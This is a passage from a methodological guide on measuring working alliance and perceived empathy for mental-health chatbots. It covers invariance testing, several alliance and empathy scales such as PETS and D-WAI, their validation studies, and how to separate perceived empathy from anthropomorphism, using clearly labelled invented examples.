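The loading is how much the answer rises when the bond grows by one unit. The intercept is the predicted answer for someone whose felt bond is zero. To compare therapists with bots, a researcher fits the model to ratings of both, then adds three requirements one at a time, checking after each whether the fit gets noticeably worse. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* (Luo, Bugatti and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps.

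1. The factors must be the same (configural invariance). If clients distinguish a therapist's bond, goals and tasks, but users judge a bot only on whether it is nice and whether it is useful, the subscales have no counterpart for the bot.
2. The loadings must be the same (metric invariance). Suppose almost everyone gives a polite bot a 4 for respect, however attached they are to it. The loading is then close to zero, and the item reveals nothing about the bond.
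3. The intercepts must be the same (scalar invariance). People who feel an equally strong bond must give the same answers on average, whether they are rating a therapist or a bot. A researcher can compare the means only if this holds too.

An invented example shows how a shifted intercept produces a false tie. Suppose the felt bond is measured from 0 to 10 and averages 8 among therapy clients and 4 among bot users. Every item has a loading of 0.25 and an intercept of 2 when people rate a therapist. The intercepts are higher when people rate a bot, because users see nothing disrespectful or unfriendly in a courteous script and rate it highly without feeling close to it.

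| Bond item | Clients rating a therapist | Bot users, same intercepts | Bot users, shifted intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect each other | 2 + 2 = 4.0 | 2 + 1 = 3.0 | 3.6 + 1 = 4.6 |
| Likes me | 2 + 2 = 4.0 | 2 + 1 = 3.0 | 3.2 + 1 = 4.2 |
| Appreciates me | 2 + 2 = 4.0 | 2 + 1 = 3.0 | 2.8 + 1 = 3.8 |
| Cares about me | 2 + 2 = 4.0 | 2 + 1 = 3.0 | 2.4 + 1 = 3.4 |
| **Mean** | **4.0** | **3.0** | **4.0** |

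The bot and the therapist get the same score, although the bot's users feel a bond only half as strong. An invariance test would detect this if the samples were large enough. With equal loadings and equal intercepts, the gap between bot and therapist should be the same for every item, but here it ranges from +0.6 for respect to −0.6 for caring.

However, the test cannot detect a shift that affects all the items equally. If all four intercepts had risen by 1, the bot would have scored 4.0 on every item, and the model would have fitted perfectly with the same estimated bond for both groups. Only evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as users' behavior or what they say in interviews, could reveal such a shift.

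No published study appears to have tested an alliance scale for invariance between human therapists and AI systems. In the closest study, Luo and colleagues randomly assigned 145 highly educated adults with mild symptoms to an online self-help program alone, with text messages from a clinician, or with video messages from a clinician. All three groups rated "the program" on four items, such as whether it was supportive. Luo and colleagues concluded that the scores were comparable across the groups.

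In the first week, the model with equal loadings and intercepts fitted very well. By week 7 its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.10, above the 0.08 limit the researchers had set for an acceptable fit. The groups had only 44 to 57 people each, so the test could easily have missed real differences. Most importantly, nobody rated a therapist. Luo and colleagues note that an alliance with a program may differ from one with a clinician. They also call comparisons between kinds of intervention "meaningless" until someone verifies that alliance means the same thing in each. By that standard, the comparison between Woebot and group therapy is still meaningless.

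Even a comparison between two versions of the same bot can mislead. If the new version says "I'm so glad you're back," users may rate it higher on "likes me" without feeling any closer to it.

### What users mean by a bond

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, let users describe the relationship in their own words. They asked 26 university students to use two CBT chatbots, Woebot and Wysa, for two weeks each in random order. The students saved screenshots of moments that mattered to them and discussed them in weekly interviews. Eighteen described a bond or a "light bond" with at least one of the bots. Those with a bond often compared it to talking to a friend, a coach or a therapist. A light bond was more like "a friend but not too close", and one student who described a light bond said they had missed Woebot after they stopped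 using it. The other eight felt no bond with either bot. Students who felt no bond with a bot called it "just a tool" or compared it to a stranger.

Some of what the students said fits the WAI-SR well. One felt looked after by Woebot and said it seemed to care. But the four bond items don't cover other reasons students gave for feeling a bond. One student felt the relationship deepen when Woebot brought up something they had told it earlier, and another trusted it not to repeat what they said. Students also cared about whether they could type freely, who led the conversation and whether the advice was useful, which would fall under the WAI-SR's task items, if anywhere. A bot with a good memory and sound advice could therefore create what these students called a bond and still get a low score for liking its users.

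The bonds were also easy to break. One student told Wysa they were in a bad mood, hoping for comfort, and it sent a list of hotlines. Wysa's focus on good ratings reminded another student that it was "just an app". Some students recalled a moment of connection with a bot but said they had no bond with it overall. A questionnaire given right after a good conversation might record that moment but miss the student's overall judgment.

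The study doesn't show how common such bonds are. All the students came from computer science or psychology, and the interviewers asked them to describe "the relationship" with each chatbot, which invites people to find one. Xu and colleagues think their three categories correspond to high, mixed and low scores on the alliance scales, but this is still a guess because they didn't give the students any of those scales. Researchers could easily test it by giving the WAI-SR to the same people before the interview.

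A strong bond may not be a good sign either. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) analyzed Reddit posts about using AI for mental health and measured how strongly each part of the alliance was associated with a positive or negative view of that use. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect), the figure was 0.93 for tasks, 0.79 for goals and 0.12 for the bond. The first two figures are high partly because someone who writes that the exercises helped has already expressed a positive view. The low figure for the bond is more interesting, because posts that combined a strong bond with a negative view often described addiction or emotional dependence. The WAI-SR would give such users high bond scores.

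### Scales redesigned for software

Researchers have produced several alliance scales for apps and online programs, and the main difference between them is what they do about the bond.

The Digital Working Alliance Inventory (D-WAI) is a version of the questionnaire that doesn't require users to judge what an app thinks or feels. Its designers argued in *Digital mental health apps and the therapeutic alliance* that replacing the word "therapist" is not enough, because what matters face to face may matter less online. They proposed six items, which *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance and Human-Computer Interaction* prints in full and describes as informally constructed. For the two bond items, users rate whether the app encourages them to accomplish tasks and whether it supports them to overcome challenges. They can rate both without guessing at the app's feelings, but a good exercise tracker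 might also score well on them.

The D-WAI's two task items cover whether the tasks will help with the user's problem and whether the app is easy to use. An app can have either quality without the other, which probably helps explain this subscale's low alpha in *Engagement With Meditation Apps*. Malouin-Lachance and colleagues cite a later validation study in which D-WAI scores predicted how much people used an app and how far their distress fell.

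Published descriptions of the D-WAI also differ on its direction. In the meditation survey, 7 meant strong agreement, while Xu and colleagues describe a version in which 7 means strong disagreement and low scores mean a strong alliance. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports a mean total of 29.11, or about 4.9 per item, which is a fairly good alliance if high scores are better but a rather poor one if low scores are. The survey treats higher scores as stronger, but anyone collecting D-WAI scores from several papers needs to check which direction each paper uses.

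The mobile Agnew Relationship Measure (mARM) adapts a psychotherapy questionnaire with five parts: bond, partnership, confidence in the therapist, openness, and the client's initiative. Its developers first interviewed mental health clients about what an alliance with a digital program might involve. Then, as *Assessing Therapeutic Alliance in the Context of mHealth Interventions* describes, they replaced "therapist" with "app" and had participants judge how relevant each item was to apps for psychosis. The resulting questionnaire has 25 items and still measures bond. Von Wulffen, Marciniak and colleagues (2023) translated it and ran a separate validation study in *German Version of the Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure*.

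Vetting the mARM's items gives better evidence about their content than swapping a noun does, but the vetted items were about apps. The later Clare study used the mARM alongside the WAI-SR and replaced "the app" with "Clare". When the items name a character that talks, users may read them differently from the people who vetted them.

In the Working Alliance Inventory for guided internet interventions (WAI-I), the goal and task items refer to the program, and the bond items refer to the people who support the user. For example, in *Development of Therapeutic Alliance and Social Presence in a Digital Intervention*, patients rated whether their human mindfulness guides were interested in their well-being. *The Working Alliance Inventory for guided Internet interventions (WAI-I)* tested the scale on 223 patients with mild to moderate depression, comparing two-factor and three-factor models and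 correlating the scores with satisfaction and with attitudes to online therapy. This split between program and people is the cleanest solution for a program with human support. A chatbot that works alone has no human supporter for the bond items to refer to, and naming the chatbot in them would bring back the problem the scale was meant to solve, which is asking users to rate a bond with software.

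The eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory (ETAI) keeps a digital version of goals, tasks and bond and adds three parts: a sense of relatedness to the program or the people in it, accountability (the program makes users feel responsible for doing the work), and users' emotional investment in their goals. Ashur, Saar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and validating themes of the eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory*, looked for these parts in what parents said about an online parenting program. They also criticize items like "The program and I respect each other", which they think might lead people to treat the program as a person.

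Of 64 parents who gave usable written answers, 80% mentioned something about tasks, 58% relatedness and 33% accountability. Only 6% mentioned emotional investment, and nobody mentioned a bond. This last result is weaker than it looks because parents were asked how the program had changed their behavior with their child and what they liked most, which naturally led them to write about techniques. The program was also not a chatbot, and the researchers who sorted the answers into the scale's categories had developed the scale. The relatedness subscale also partly measures how far users personify the program, so a chatbot that seems more human could score higher on it without collaborating any better.

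Newer options include the WAI-TECH-SF, which Herrero, Vara and colleagues adapted for self-guided online programs. *Development of a digital therapeutic alliance scale (MM-DTA)* (Tong, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) presents another, for fully automated apps. A score on any of these scales isn't comparable to a therapist's WAI-SR score because the items differ.

For a chatbot with no human support, the mARM is probably the best starting point for claims about the user's relationship with the bot. The D-WAI is enough to support a claim that users find the bot helpful and encouraging. A company that must use the WAI-SR, perhaps to continue an earlier series of measurements, should report all three subscales and the item means. Whichever scale a company chooses, it should first ask about a dozen of its users to explain their answers aloud, starting with the items that name the bot.

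## Checking a perceived-empathy scale

Researchers wrote most measures of an AI system's perceived empathy for a single study, so these measures lack even the published record that alliance questionnaires have in psychotherapy. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots with doctors, nurses and other clinicians, and 14 of them used an unvalidated measure. The review's main result, that people find chatbots more empathic than clinicians, depends on those measures.

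### One question for a bystander

The review pooled 13 of the studies, all of which tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. On average, ChatGPT's replies scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would outscore a randomly chosen clinician's reply about 73% of the time. Individual results ranged from 0.99 in dermatologists' favor to 2.08 in ChatGPT's favor for replies to patient complaints, so the average is a poor predictor of the result in any particular setting.

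Most of the studies follow the basic design of the earliest one, by Ayers and colleagues (2023), which compared ChatGPT's answers to health questions on Reddit with physicians' answers. Health professionals rated "the empathy or bedside manner provided" from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written each answer. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers as empathic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. Later studies covered other medical specialties and used other raters, but most kept the anonymous replies and the single question.

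None of the 15 studies had people rate replies to their own questions. One study collected 2,164 live queries from hospital outpatients, but the raters were outsiders who read the transcripts. Other studies recruited patients with the relevant disease as raters. These patients may know better than a surgeon what a worried patient wants to hear, but they still have to guess what the person asking wanted. The choice of rater can change the result. In a study of questions about lupus, patients who read the English replies put ChatGPT 1.32 points ahead on a scale from 0 to 10, while rheumatologists put it only 0.13 ahead. For the Chinese replies, rheumatologists gave ChatGPT a larger lead than patients did.

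A single question can't explain such a pattern, because it doesn't show what the raters had in mind. Someone who finds a reply friendly but obtuse, for example, has to combine both impressions in one score. The wording also varied between studies. Some raters judged how "empathetic or friendly" a reply was, others judged its "compassion", and others scored it under only the heading "Empathy".

Single questions also tend to be noisy, and only three of the studies reported a test of reliability. But noise is unlikely to explain ChatGPT's lead, because random error spreads the ratings out and makes a standardized difference smaller. If half of the variance in the ratings were random error, a true difference of 1.23 would be measured as 0.87. A more serious possibility is that raters were responding to something other than empathy, such as length. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction,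 medical students rated ChatGPT's full replies as more empathic than the clinicians' replies, but found no significant difference between its brief replies and the clinicians'.

The one study with a validated instrument used the ten-item Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure. ChatGPT beat neurologists by 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, or 0.15 standard deviations, its smallest lead in any of the pooled studies. The better scale may not explain the small lead, because this study also used the older model and replies to only four patient emails. CARE's validation also doesn't fully apply to these ratings, since its developers wrote it for patients who had just seen a doctor.

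### How researchers built PETS

Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, set out to replace these improvised measures with a single scale for chatbots, robots and apps. They worked in five steps:

1. They interviewed 18 experts, mostly in human-computer interaction or psychology, and turned what they said into 100 statements.
2. Eight other experts rated how relevant each statement was, which removed 55.
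3. Two of the researchers and four outside colleagues discussed the remaining 45, dropped nine and added two reworded ones, leaving 38.
4. In an online survey, 324 people each rated one of 18 imaginary systems on all 38 statements. Factor analysis and other statistical checks reduced the list to 12.
5. A new sample of 200 people led the researchers to drop two more. Another 100 people confirmed the ten-item version, and a final 96 filled it in alongside other questionnaires.

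Nobody used a working system at any stage. The imaginary systems came in pairs, such as a robot in a doctor's waiting room that chatted with the patient and offered comfort, and a kiosk there that collected health information. In the fourth step, people read or listened to a script and imagined being the user. For the fifth, the researchers made four short videos, bringing the total to 22 scenarios.

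The ten remaining statements form two subscales. Emotional Responsiveness has six, including "The system considered my mental state" and "The system expressed emotions". Understanding and Trust has four: three about whether the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and "I trusted the system". The overall score, from 0 to 100, is the average of all ten answers.

This is far more work than writing one question, but some of the choices are debatable. Schmidmaier and colleagues cite a guideline that expert agreement on a statement's relevance should be at least 0.78. They kept statements above 0.6, so 32 of the 45 that went forward fell short of the guideline. They then cut some of the most obvious candidates on statistical grounds. "The system understood my perspective" is close to a textbook definition of cognitive empathy, but they cut it because it fitted both clusters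 about equally well. They kept "I trusted the system", which fitted one cluster neatly.

The scenarios may also partly explain the two clusters. The analysis mixed comforting robots with plain apps, so any two features that the designers gave the robots but not the apps will be correlated in the ratings. Among users of a single chatbot, ratings of showing interest and expressing emotion might vary separately.

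### Trust inside an empathy score

The argument for the trust statement is that it came out of the expert interviews and that people's answers to it correlated positively with their answers about being understood. Schmidmaier and colleagues suggest that a system that seems to know its user well also seems more competent and trustworthy.

However, trust also changes for reasons unrelated to empathy. Suppose a company announces a data leak and every user's trust rating falls from 80 to 20. The Understanding and Trust score drops by 15 points and the PETS total by 6, although the chatbot's replies have not changed. During the scale's development, some participants worried about privacy and surveillance by the systems meant to be empathic.

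The statement about trust is most problematic in research on trust. Schmidmaier and colleagues list trust among the outcomes that PETS might predict, but a score that contains a trust rating will correlate with trust whether or not empathy has any effect. The subscale can't replace a trust questionnaire either, since its correlation with one was 0.30 for the part about performance and about zero for the part about understanding. For most purposes, it makes sense to collect the trust rating, report it separately and average the other nine ratings.

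Removing it leaves the subscale's other problem, which is that a system can understand someone's goals without any empathy. The researchers' own results show this once an apparent error is corrected. They recommend comparing new results with the scores of the four systems in their videos, but the printed averages for Understanding and Trust don't match the printed totals. By the published formula, the empathic game companion's subscale scores of 76.2 and 49.7 give a total of 65.6, but the paper reports 75.5. Multiplying the Understanding and Trust averages by 1.5 reproduces all four printed totals. Dividing the sum of four answers by six instead of four would produce this error.

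| System in the video | Emotional Responsiveness | Understanding and Trust, as printed | Understanding and Trust, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot companion for a board game | 76 | 50 | 75 |
| App for logging game moves | 18 | 37 | 56 |
| Empathic voice assistant at work | 61 | 40 | 60 |
| Ordinary office software | 11 | 16 | 24 |

The game app had no voice and showed no emotion, yet it scored 56 for Understanding and Trust, almost as high as the empathic assistant at work. Their scores for Emotional Responsiveness differed by 43 points. A company that wants to claim its users felt emotionally understood should therefore report the two subscales separately. It also should not treat an Understanding and Trust score of 55 as good just because it is above the printed 50.

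### Other scales

The Robot's Perceived Empathy scale (RoPE) is older than PETS and has less evidence behind it. Hitos-García, Gutiérrez-Vela and colleagues (2026) compared instruments for perceived empathy in *Empatía Percibida en Interacciones Humano-Agente*. In RoPE's original paper, they found only a preliminary expert review and plans for a test using recordings of a small robot. In a later study, users of a medical chatbot completed the scale, and scores varied with how the chatbot replied. The researchers called for larger samples.

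The Empathy Scale for Human-Computer Communication (ESHCC) is for an observer who reads the conversation. It has nine items reworded from a scale for rating therapists and a new one about "fallacy avoidance", meaning the system shouldn't claim experiences it can't have had. Several observers can score the same conversation, which is impossible with a user scale.

Suh and colleagues wrote seven statements for users of text chatbots, one for each kind of behavior in their SENSE-7 framework. These behaviors include recognizing the user's feelings, showing curiosity and remembering earlier details.

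| Scale | Target | Rater | Items | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | Any interactive system | User | 10 | Factor analyses, repeat ratings and comparison with other scales, all with imagined or filmed systems |
| RoPE | Robots | User | 16 or 18, depending on the source | Expert review, and one chatbot study in which scores followed changes in the replies |
| ESHCC | Chatbots and voice assistants | Observer | 10 | None when PETS came out |
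| SENSE-7 statements | Text chatbots | User | 7 | Consistency between items, and a comparison of four working chatbots |

These scales also have different standards for good behavior. In some of the PETS scenarios, an empathic system responded to the user's frustration with lines like "I'm getting angry too", and systems score higher on one PETS item for expressing emotions. An observer using the ESHCC might mark the same line down because a program can't get angry. A chatbot that admits it has no feelings could therefore score higher than a more emotional one on the ESHCC but lower on PETS.

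RoPE has a different limitation, which is that not all of its items apply to every user. The list in the HRI Scale Database includes "the robot comforts me when I am upset", which someone who only wanted help with a letter can't sensibly answer. That person may disagree with the item, which would lower the system's score even though it did nothing wrong.

### Known-groups tests

In a known-groups test, researchers check whether a scale gives a higher score to a system they already know is more empathic than another. For AI, they usually create the groups themselves by making several versions of a system.

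PETS easily distinguished the systems designed to be empathic from the others, with scores 2.65 standard deviations higher on Emotional Responsiveness and 1.12 higher on Understanding and Trust. But the empathic designs were talking, encouraging companions and the others were silent software, so a scale for how lively or talkative a system is would probably have distinguished them too. The test is therefore little evidence that PETS could distinguish two versions of one chatbot.

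Such an extreme contrast can also make a scale look more stable than it is. Twelve weeks later, 51 of the participants rated the videos again, and their two sets of Emotional Responsiveness scores correlated at 0.92. Assuming people saw the same kind of system both times, the gap between the empathic systems and the others would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.64, even if the first and second scores were unrelated among people who saw the same kind of system.

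Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, reported in *Perception of Empathy in Mental Health Care Through Voice-Based Conversational Agent Prototypes*. They made nine synthetic female voices responding to a mental health helpline caller, and used speech software to give each a low, medium or high level of empathy. Each of 306 psychology students rated three of the voices on a seven-item scale of perceived emotional intelligence and on a single empathy question scored from 0 to 10.

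The students rated the high-empathy voices above the low-empathy ones, by 0.82 points on the single question and 3.9 points on the seven-item scale, which has a maximum of 70. The medium-empathy voices did not differ significantly from either. Differences between voices accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in scores on the seven-item scale and 2.5% on the single question, while differences between students accounted for 63% and 46%.

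Raters' backgrounds could affect scores more than how much empathy the researchers had put into the voice. On the seven-item scale, students of Asian background gave scores 6.5 points higher than students from Australia, New Zealand and the rest of Oceania, a larger gap than the one between the high- and low-empathy voices. A company that tested its old chatbot mainly in Sydney and its new one mainly in Singapore might mistake a difference between raters for an improvement in the chatbot. The gap could come from how people use rating scales or from what they hear in a voice, and the study can't separate the two.

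It is also hard to say why the medium voices failed to stand out. Perhaps the scales weren't sensitive enough. Nine voices are very few for detecting a small difference between levels, however many students rate them. Or the medium voices may have sounded medium only to the research team, whose members had judged the levels. Sanjeewa and colleagues conclude that the scales failed to identify medium empathy correctly, and suggest that people might need educating about how speech conveys empathy.

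That conclusion treats the researchers' setting as the right answer. If the scale is supposed to measure perceived empathy and listeners hear no difference between the voices, then the voices don't differ in perceived empathy, and low scores for the "better" voice are not a mistake. Before using such voices to test a scale, researchers could play them in pairs to a separate group and ask which speaker seemed to understand the caller better. If most of that group heard a difference but the scale's scores didn't show it, the scale would have a real problem.

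The study also offers some support for using single questions. The one-question ratings correlated at 0.83 with the seven-item scores and distinguished high from low empathy about as well. Part of that agreement comes from the same people answering both in one sitting, but one clearly worded question may still be enough to compare overall impressions. The additional items are useful when a researcher wants to know what those impressions are based on, but only if people give different answers to different items.

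Suh and colleagues came closest to the comparison a developer usually needs. They randomly assigned employees of a large technology company to one of four chatbots without telling them which they had. Two of the chatbots were GPT-4, one with instructions to be more empathic and one without. After adjusting for other factors, users rated the version without the instructions 0.35 points lower on a five-point scale. This is good evidence that the seven statements can detect a modest change in a working chatbot, but it is weaker because the instructions described the same seven behaviors that users rated.

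### From single replies to a whole conversation

The employees chose their own topics, from writing tasks to family conflicts, and their conversations averaged ten replies. Afterward they rated each reply and then the conversation as a whole. They could mark a reply "N/A" if empathy wasn't relevant to it, and did so for more than half of the 6,997 replies. The rating of a whole conversation therefore usually reflects a minority of the chatbot's replies.

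Conversations with at least one reply rated poor had overall scores 0.66 points lower, other things being equal. That is more than simple averaging would produce. Users rated about five replies per conversation for empathy, and lowering one of five ratings from 4 to 2 reduces the average by only 0.4. Some conversations had several poor replies, which would explain part of the difference. The order of the tasks may also have contributed, since users gave the overall score just after rating each reply, when they could easily recall the poor ones. The effect could be smaller in an ordinary app, where users don't reread the conversation before scoring it.

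Whether a reply was judged poor depended heavily on the user. One user opened with "simple steps to adopt", received advice about adopting a child, and later explained that the question was about adopting leadership skills. The same user marked replies down for not suggesting videos, despite never asking for any. People who trusted AI more gave higher ratings, while those more interested in using it every day gave lower ones. Users' age, gender and own level of empathy made no significant difference on average. After allowing for everything measured, lasting differences between users still accounted for about a fifth of the variation in overall scores.

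Unlike in the breast reconstruction study, longer replies did not get significantly higher ratings. Someone comparing two anonymous answers may take length as a sign of care, but a user who has to read and act on the answer has less reason to. One employee told the chatbot that its list of seven suggestions was overwhelming, and it apologized and sent another list.

The seven statements had an alpha of 0.94 for whole conversations, which suggests that they largely measure a single overall impression. Suh and colleagues argue that the differences between them still matter, and in 8% of the replies where all seven applied, users rated one behavior as good and another as poor. The separate ratings are therefore useful for finding out what went wrong in a particular reply, but they don't justify publishing seven separate findings about a chatbot.

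When each conversation gets only one score, at the end of the chat, the average can hide poor results in the conversations that matter most. Suppose chatbot A scores 4.0 in every conversation, while chatbot B scores 4.2 in four out of five and 3.2 in the fifth, so both average 4.0. If B's low scores come from conversations with distressed users, A is the better choice. This worry is realistic, because one employee who wrote about the heartbreak of suing a sister received a stock reply that the chatbot was "unable to provide the help that you need". Developers should at least report how many conversations scored low and what they were about, and ask users to point out any poor replies.

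### A checklist for choosing a scale

The HRI Scale Database's 13 points are mostly about how a scale was built. PETS would meet most of them, although its 324 raters for 38 statements fall a little short of the recommended ten people per item. Hitos-García and colleagues add questions about fit, such as what kind of system the scale is for, whose point of view it measures and whether it has too many items for older people. A well-built scale can still be wrong for a particular study, so the checklist below covers one use of PETS, comparing the old and new versions of a text chatbot for lonely adults.

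| Question | Answer for PETS |
|---|---|
| Does the rater match the claim? | Yes. The claim is about how users felt, and users do the rating. |
| Do all the items suit this chatbot? | Not quite. If the new version stops claiming to have feelings, it may lose points on "The system expressed emotions". |
| Have people like these users answered it? | Probably few. The samples came from an online panel, with average ages in the thirties, and most participants had degrees and lived in Europe. |
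| Can users report a bad experience? | Only by disagreeing with positive statements. The experts rejected most of the negative items, including "The system tried to manipulate me", and later steps removed the rest. |
| Can it detect a difference this small? | Unknown. The published contrasts are much larger. |
| Did its developers test it on working systems? | No. Later studies have used it with real chatbots, some of them with very few participants. |
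| Do its scores predict what users do later? | The developers left this for future work. |

PETS is a reasonable choice if the company runs a small test first. It could make a third version of the chatbot that ignores half of what users say about their feelings, and randomly assign people to that version or the current one. If scores on the Emotional Responsiveness subscale hardly differ between the two, the scale is unlikely to pick up the subtler change in the new release, and the company should try another scale. If the scores clearly differ, the company should choose this subscale as the main outcome before the main study begins, and add an open question about anything the chatbot got wrong.

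## Separating perceived empathy from human-likeness

A new release of a chatbot often changes more than its replies. The company may also give it a name, a face or a voice, or have it write "I feel" instead of "this may help". If the perceived-empathy score then rises, the replies may have improved, or users may only be anthropomorphizing the chatbot more, which means attributing more human traits, feelings or intentions to it.

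*Watching AI Think* shows how much a score can change while the advice stays the same. Its 234 participants each described a bad habit and a recent upset to a chatbot, which used one prompt to generate everyone's advice. About a third of them first saw five seconds of the chatbot's "thinking", which was a sentence or two about wanting to support the user without judgment. They gave the chatbot an average PETS score of 55.6, compared with 45.8 from people who saw no thinking. Some of them called it "human" or compared it to a friend, although others found its sympathy fake. The delay alone doesn't explain the difference, because a group that waited just as long while reading about the chatbot's expertise rated it 10 points lower on Emotional Responsiveness than the group that read about support.

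The extra sentences mentioned the user's own problem, so they might reasonably make someone feel understood. A name or profile picture contains no information about that problem, so a score that rises because of one is harder to defend.

### Measures of anthropomorphism

Some questionnaires measure a person's general tendency to see minds in things. The best known is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ). Its 15 items, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025), ask people to rate animals, natural entities and devices from 0 to 10 on questions such as "To what extent does the average fish have free will?" In *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, participants also answered 15 control items, such as how lethargic the average camera is. People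 who give high ratings on an item like this may give high ratings to everything, including a chatbot's empathy.

Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010) introduced the IDAQ in *Who Sees Human?* and found that its scores predict how much people trust an agent. PETS includes an item about trust, so people with high IDAQ scores, who readily see minds in things, may give a chatbot a higher PETS score whatever its replies are like.

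Other questionnaires measure users' impressions of a particular system. Bartneck and three colleagues developed the Godspeed series of short questionnaires on robots' anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. Users rate the robot on five-point scales between opposites, such as "Machinelike" and "Humanlike". The series is popular, but the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) rates it at only 23% for good practice. One of the five anthropomorphism items, from "Moving rigidly" to "Moving elegantly", makes no sense for a text chatbot.

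Mind-attribution items are more direct questions about whether the system has a mind of its own or can experience emotions, as in Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*. The "empathy" in that title is what users felt for a chatbot that repeatedly mislabeled pictures, so anyone collecting results on perceived empathy needs to check whether a study measured the system's empathy for users or users' empathy for the system.

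A person's general tendency to anthropomorphize is a poor predictor of their impression of a given system. In *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, a study of robot pets, scores on the IDAQ, which measures this tendency, explained only about 6% of the variance in how alive people found the robots.

The impression measures overlap with empathy scales, sometimes almost word for word:

| Human-likeness item | Similar item in an empathy scale |
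|---|---|
| "Machinelike" to "Humanlike" (Godspeed) | A complaint about "fixed and automatic" responses (RoPE) |
| "Apathetic" to "Responsive" (Godspeed) | "The chatbot showed interest in me" (PETS) |
| Can experience emotions (mind attribution) | "The chatbot expressed emotions" (PETS) |

Measures of anthropomorphism can also include empathy. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), users rated a chatbot on ten attributes meant to measure anthropomorphism, including empathy. A researcher who correlates such a measure with a perceived empathy scale is partly correlating empathy with itself.

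### Confounder, mediator or part of the construct

Suppose the new version of a chatbot scores 10 points higher on PETS than the old one, and users rate it one point more humanlike on a five-point scale. Among users of the same version, each extra point of human-likeness goes with 6 extra points on PETS. A researcher who adjusts for human-likeness subtracts those 6 points and reports a difference of 4. Whether 4 is a better answer than 10 depends on what caused what, and there are at least three possibilities.

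- Human-likeness may be a confounder, something that accompanies the supposed cause and affects the result on its own. In this diagram, one arrow runs from better replies to the empathy score. Another runs from the name and photo, which the company added in the same release, to human-likeness and then to the score. Six of the 10 points have nothing to do with the replies, so 4 is the right estimate of what the better replies achieved.
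- Human-likeness may be a mediator, a step on the way from the cause to the result. Both versions have the same name and photo, and only the replies differ. An arrow runs from better replies to human-likeness, because a system that grasps what people mean seems more like a person, and from there to the empathy score. All 10 points come from the replies, and the adjustment throws away 6 of them.
- Human-likeness may be part of the construct. If users mean by "empathic" partly that the system responds as a person would, no arrow runs between the two, because one contains the other. Subtracting human-likeness then leaves a score for something else, perhaps accuracy or tact.

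The ratings are the same in all three cases, so no statistical test on them can show which diagram is correct. The researcher has to know what the company changed. If the release changed both the photo and the replies, and better replies also make the chatbot seem more human, the effect of the replies is somewhere between 4 and 10 points, and adjustment can't give the exact figure.

There is decent evidence that good replies make a system seem human. In their first study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes, then asked what had made it feel like a human or not. The most common answers were about the flow of the conversation (32%) and whether the chatbot understood the user's perspective (24%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious on a survey item. Because understanding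 the user's perspective is close to what an empathy scale should measure, adjusting for human-likeness would remove some of what the scale is meant to capture.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, found something similar in an interface with no face, voice or conversation. They showed 306 people English texts that a system called TransLingo had supposedly translated into Chinese and back. For simple stories, people who saw more faithful versions rated the translation higher and attributed more humanlike abilities to the system. No such difference appeared for difficult philosophical prose, where readers probably couldn't tell which version was more faithful. Mao and colleagues tested the two kinds of translation in different periods, so the evidence is weaker than a fully randomized experiment would provide.

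If users complete the IDAQ before they first see the chatbot, its replies can't have influenced their answers, so a researcher can safely adjust for their IDAQ scores. This is especially useful when users chose the version themselves, since people who readily see minds in things may prefer the one with a face. If users give a Godspeed rating after the conversation, the replies may have influenced it. Researchers should therefore report that rating next to the empathy score, and adjust for it only when they have good reason to think the replies did not affect it. Even then, adjusting for a noisy human-likeness rating would remove only part of the 6 points.

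### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

A more basic check is for discriminant validity, whether people's answers distinguish the two attributes at all. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares the correlations between items of different scales with those between items of the same scale:

HTMT = mean *r* between the scales / √(mean *r* within scale A × mean *r* within scale B)

The ratio estimates how strongly the two attributes would correlate if the scales had no random error. A ratio near 1 means the scales don't distinguish between the attributes. Researchers commonly treat a ratio above 0.90 as a failure to separate them, and stricter researchers use a cutoff of 0.85.

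In this invented example, users of one chatbot answered three empathy items and three human-likeness items. The table shows the nine correlations between each empathy item and each human-likeness item.

| Empathy item | Humanlike | Lifelike | Conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood my needs | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Considered my mental state | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Expressed emotions | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

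The correlations between empathy items and human-likeness items average 0.48. Within the empathy scale, the first two items correlate at 0.64, and "expressed emotions" correlates with them at 0.48 and 0.50, for a mean of 0.54. The human-likeness items correlate with each other at 0.60 on average. Dividing 0.48 by the geometric mean of the two within-scale averages, √(0.54 × 0.60) = 0.57, gives a ratio of 0.84.

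The scale just passes the stricter limit, so you could not tell from the ratio alone that one item is a problem. "Expressed emotions" correlates at 0.66 on average with the human-likeness items and only 0.49 with the rest of its own scale. Without it, the ratio falls to 0.39 / √(0.64 × 0.60) = 0.63. A company that wants to know whether users felt understood should leave that item out of the score.

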